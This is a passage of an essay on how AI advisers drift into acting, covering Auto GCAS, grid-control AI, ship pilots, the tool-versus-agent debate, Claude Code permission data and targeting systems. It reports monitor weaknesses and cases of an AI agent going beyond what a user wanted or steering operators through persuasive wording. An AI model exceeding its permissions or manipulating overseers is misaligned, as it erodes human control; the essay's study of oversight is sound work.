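The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, the highest of several published counts. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, and the newer F-35 has had it since 2019. A photo caption in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes staff still maintaining the F-16 version in March 2026. A count of rescues doesn't measure how often the system fails or steps in needlessly, but the 12 pilots would probably have died if it had only given advice.

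Before the Air Force relied on Auto GCAS, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 560, a run that long without one would have happened only about 5% of the time. The tests are evidence of reliability only in similar conditions, but engineers could create the relevant conditions by pointing an aircraft at the ground, at a safe height if necessary, and checking whether it pulled up.

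An AI that advises grid operators cannot be tested in a comparable way, because nobody can stage 1,670 regional emergencies with real households, and simulations leave out whatever their designers failed to imagine. Auto GCAS also serves one simple aim that every pilot shares, whereas cutting power to a district means choosing who is harmed.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A needless recovery usually disrupts a flight for a few seconds, though in combat it could expose the pilot to danger, while a needless power cut leaves a whole district without electricity. Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has no time left to decide, whereas MISO's operators did have time.

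Some grid failures spread too fast for people to respond. If engineers can define a rescue precisely enough to test it as the Air Force tested its own, they can build a dedicated device to perform it, without giving a general AI system access to the breakers.

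## How advisers come to act

The US Air Force deliberately gave Auto GCAS control of the aircraft, after extensive tests. An adviser can also gain power without anyone deciding to grant it. In *drift*, the adviser gradually comes to make the real decisions while its formal role stays advisory. The manual for the grid control room may still name the operator as the decider, and the operator may still open every breaker by hand, but if nobody has weighed a recommendation for months, the AI system is choosing which homes lose power.

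AI advisers come to act through habit and convenience. Over a long run of good advice, people slowly develop automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on the system. Managers also find it convenient to let the system fill in a form or send a message, and each addition removes a step at which somebody might have stopped.

### Signs of drift

Since the manual doesn't change, a utility has to look for drift in its records and procedures.

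| Sign | Why it is worrying | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept nearly every recommendation | They may have stopped judging | The advice is nearly always right |
| Operators spend only seconds on each decision | They cannot have checked the grounds | They checked the situation beforehand |
| Rejecting advice takes more paperwork than accepting it | Tired people choose the easier option | Managers need to know why operators reject advice |
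| The system gets new tools for convenience | It can do more without a person | The tools only let it read data |

A utility can interpret a high acceptance rate better if it knows how often the advice is sound. Suppose engineers review 1,000 recommendations and judge 900 sound, but the operators accepted 990. The operators rejected only 10, so they accepted at least 90 of the 100 unsound ones. In general, if operators accept a share A of the advice and a share s is sound, then at least A − s of all the recommendations were both unsound and accepted.

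Time sets a similar limit. If rerunning a simulation takes five minutes and operators typically decide in 15 seconds, they are not rerunning simulations.

Drift is not inevitable. The Kenyan clinical officers had the opposite problem and neglected good advice.

### The captain and the pilot

For centuries, ships have carried advisers who give orders. A ship's pilot is a local expert who comes aboard to guide the vessel through a harbour, river or canal. In most waters the captain stays in command and is responsible for the ship. But the pilot usually gives steering and engine orders directly to the crew, because relaying each one through the captain would take too long.

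British law defines a pilot as someone who does not belong to the ship but has "the conduct" of it. Under the Pilotage Act 1987, taking a compulsory pilot does not reduce the owner's or captain's liability for damage. Guidance from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, also leaves the captain responsible for the ship's safety while a pilot is aboard.

A ship's captain can overrule the harbour pilot, but to do so the captain must spot a mistake in an unfamiliar harbour, perhaps within a minute, and contradict someone whose job is to know the place better. Few grid operators would find it easier to contradict an AI system that has analysed every power line in the region.

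The Panama Canal is an exception. Its rules give the pilot, who works for the canal authority, control of the ship's navigation and movement, so the pilot is formally more than an adviser. The authority accepts liability for much of the damage its staff cause. If a utility's operators cannot realistically judge the AI system's recommendations, it would be more honest to follow the canal's example and hold the managers who installed the system responsible for the results.

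#### The *Cosco Busan*

On 7 November 2007 the container ship *Cosco Busan* left Oakland, California, in thick fog with a local pilot aboard. It struck the protective fender around a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and spilled about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil. On the way, the pilot had asked the captain about red triangles on the electronic chart. The pilot apparently thought they marked the middle of the gap between two towers, but they marked buoys near the tower that the ship hit.

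The US National Transportation Safety Board found that prescription medicines had impaired the pilot's thinking. It also blamed the captain's ineffective supervision of the pilot and poor communication between the two before and during the trip. The captain had the authority to delay the departure or stop the ship, but the two had never gone through the route thoroughly, so the captain had little to check the pilot's orders against. Prosecutors charged the pilot, who went to prison for ten months, but not the captain.

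If the captain and the pilot had agreed beforehand where the ship would turn and at what speed, the captain could have noticed a departure from the plan without knowing the harbour. A grid operator could likewise ask the AI system at noon what it would recommend if line 12 became overloaded. If the system recommends something else at ten past four, the operator knows to ask what has changed.

### Why tools tend to become agents

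Cost is another reason for organisations to let advisers act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. Gwern quotes this argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, then argues against it.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky pointed out that in most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what follows it. A tool would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would have nothing to gain from the user's decision.

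A programmer who can replace "carry out the plan" with "display the plan" can also change it back, so the advisory-only design withholds the credentials needed to act as well.

An AI also stops being a tool if it chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's essay, suggests that a tool should work out the answer separately from how to present it. If a supplier trains the grid AI to write recommendations that operators accept, the acceptance rate will rise, and the system will influence their decisions even though it can't operate the breakers itself.

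#### The case that tools lose

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow agents down, and that this matters more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50, making the process 1.2 times as fast. If a better system needs only 5 minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5, making the process three times as fast. The same 10-minute check now loses the organisation far more output. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the whole economy, where the tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, creating pressure to automate them.

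The person may also stop adding anything. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the machine's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives data. An agent can also do anything a tool can by limiting itself to talking, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that AI companies build agents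 because customers want them.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler route. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If a utility asked the grid AI how to prevent overloads next summer, the AI might honestly recommend being connected to the breakers.

#### Replies to Gwern

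One reply is that tools and agents will specialise. Much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, so the most expensive part of an AI system could remain a predictor even if agents also exist. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Scientist AI's designers accept, software can turn a predictor into an agent.

A better reply is that an AI can do more than give advice without being free to act as it likes. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how fast to adjust a model during training. An adviser can make all of these choices without access to a breaker. The claim that an agent is always at least as good as an adviser also assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and it compares performance without counting the harm from a bad action.

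Competitive pressure also varies by industry. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses to a faster rival within seconds. A regulated utility has no such rival in its district. American reactors have kept an adviser on shift for more than forty years because the rules require it, although many plants merged the post with an operator's. The utility's incentive to let advisers act comes mainly from staff costs and impatience, which its managers and regulator can resist.

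### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, provide the best recent evidence of drift. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so even a careful user would have approved nearly all of them.

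Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

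An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both a tester and the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures support a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had little at stake because the code was not theirs. The automated check also did worse on real cases, letting through 17% of 52 actions in Anthropic's earlier evaluation in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Still, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is so low that having little at stake is unlikely to explain all of it.

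Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan comes before the work and describes a choice that the user understands, while a permission request shows a single command in the middle of a job. The captain of the *Cosco Busan* likewise heard one steering order at a time. An organisation that wants people to keep making decisions should probably ask them to make fewer, larger ones.

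#### From approving to watching

Many users stopped approving each command individually. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For example, a rule allowing Python programs also allowed deleting files or sending them to a stranger, since a Python program can do both. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the permission checks.

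In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After 750 sessions the share was above 40%, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent had also risen, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default setting, so some people may simply have taken a while to change it.

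Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This can be sensible for code, since programmers keep old versions and can undo most mistakes. It works badly when an AI can cut power to a hospital, because the hospital will have lost power by the time the operator steps in.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This was an open decision backed by published evidence rather than drift, though users had been drifting for months before it. The company reports that business customers who adopted the new mode proposed about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and that would surely include changes to a control room.

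#### Evidence from other companies

The volume of work makes careful supervision harder. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the code changes proposed on the software platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Amplifying (2026) examined 268 agent-written changes that significant projects had accepted that summer and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and someone may have read a change without leaving a review.

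Not all the evidence points to declining care. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agents. Those who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. Some of the comparison group may have used AI in ways that left no trace, but the study still gives good reason to doubt that agents cause every hasty review.

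Large AI companies say that people still play a part in their research. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concludes that some parts are being automated but "humans remain involved". OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither statement shows who made the decisions, since a person involved in a piece of work may have designed it or only fixed a line. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of whether oversight is keeping pace with automation, something that tests of a model's ability cannot show.

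OpenAI's results show why trust in an AI agent on one task should not extend to another. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. An engineer who got used to accepting the checks and then accepted the code as readily would usually be accepting failed work.

### Support for military targeting

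Armed forces use AI systems to suggest targets, and they publish little about how people review the suggestions. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war that began in October 2023. Sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

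The Israeli military disputed this, describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum time for a decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants such systems to support human judgement and not replace it. It recommends that the people using them have the time and information to check the output against other sources, even if this slows operations.

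Review time alone cannot settle the dispute over Lavender. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a case that an analyst has already investigated, but nobody could investigate one in that time. An attribution log could show whether reviewers were confirming investigated cases or approving uninvestigated ones, because it would record what else each reviewer had examined and how often reviewers said no.

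### Slowing drift down

One countermeasure is to limit how many decisions a person handles. If an operator can spend four hours of an eight-hour shift checking advice, and a proper check takes five minutes, the operator can do 48 checks. If the AI system makes 200 recommendations, the operator has an average of only 72 seconds for each. Anthropic's testers got worse as the requests accumulated, which supports a limit, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so a limit won't be enough by itself. The limit must also never hide a warning, since the 49th recommendation may concern a regional blackout. When an operator reaches the limit, a second operator should step in, and managers should cut the number of minor recommendations.

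Planted test cases directly measure whether people still notice bad advice. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A utility could slip flawed recommendations into the next day's planning, where software can reveal the test before anyone acts. Planting them during a live emergency would be reckless, because an operator might black out a district or dismiss a real warning as a test. Managers also need many cases before they judge anyone, because an operator who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

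Reviewing acceptance rates takes less work but is easier to misuse. If managers demand that operators reject 10% of the advice, operators will reject some at random, which lowers accuracy. The rate is more useful as a warning sign. If acceptance climbs from 90% to 98% and engineers find that the advice hasn't improved, someone should find out why operators are accepting more of it. Awan's study suggests comparing those operators with colleagues who do similar work without the adviser, to check whether a staff shortage is making everyone hurry.

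None of these measures stops the system from collecting tools, so each new tool should need formal permission. Whoever requests a tool should state the worst that the system could do with it, because reviewers can't judge the risk from a name like "run Python". Reviewers also have to consider the tools together. Reading the repair schedule and sending email both seem harmless, but a system with both could ask a crew to take a line out of service. Permission should expire unless someone renews it, and the person who grants it should work outside the control room, where the tool's convenience is less tempting. If the AI system recommended the tool, the requester should disclose that.

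The process also has to be quick. The payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. If a utility takes six months to approve a harmless read-only display, its operators will probably find another way to get one.
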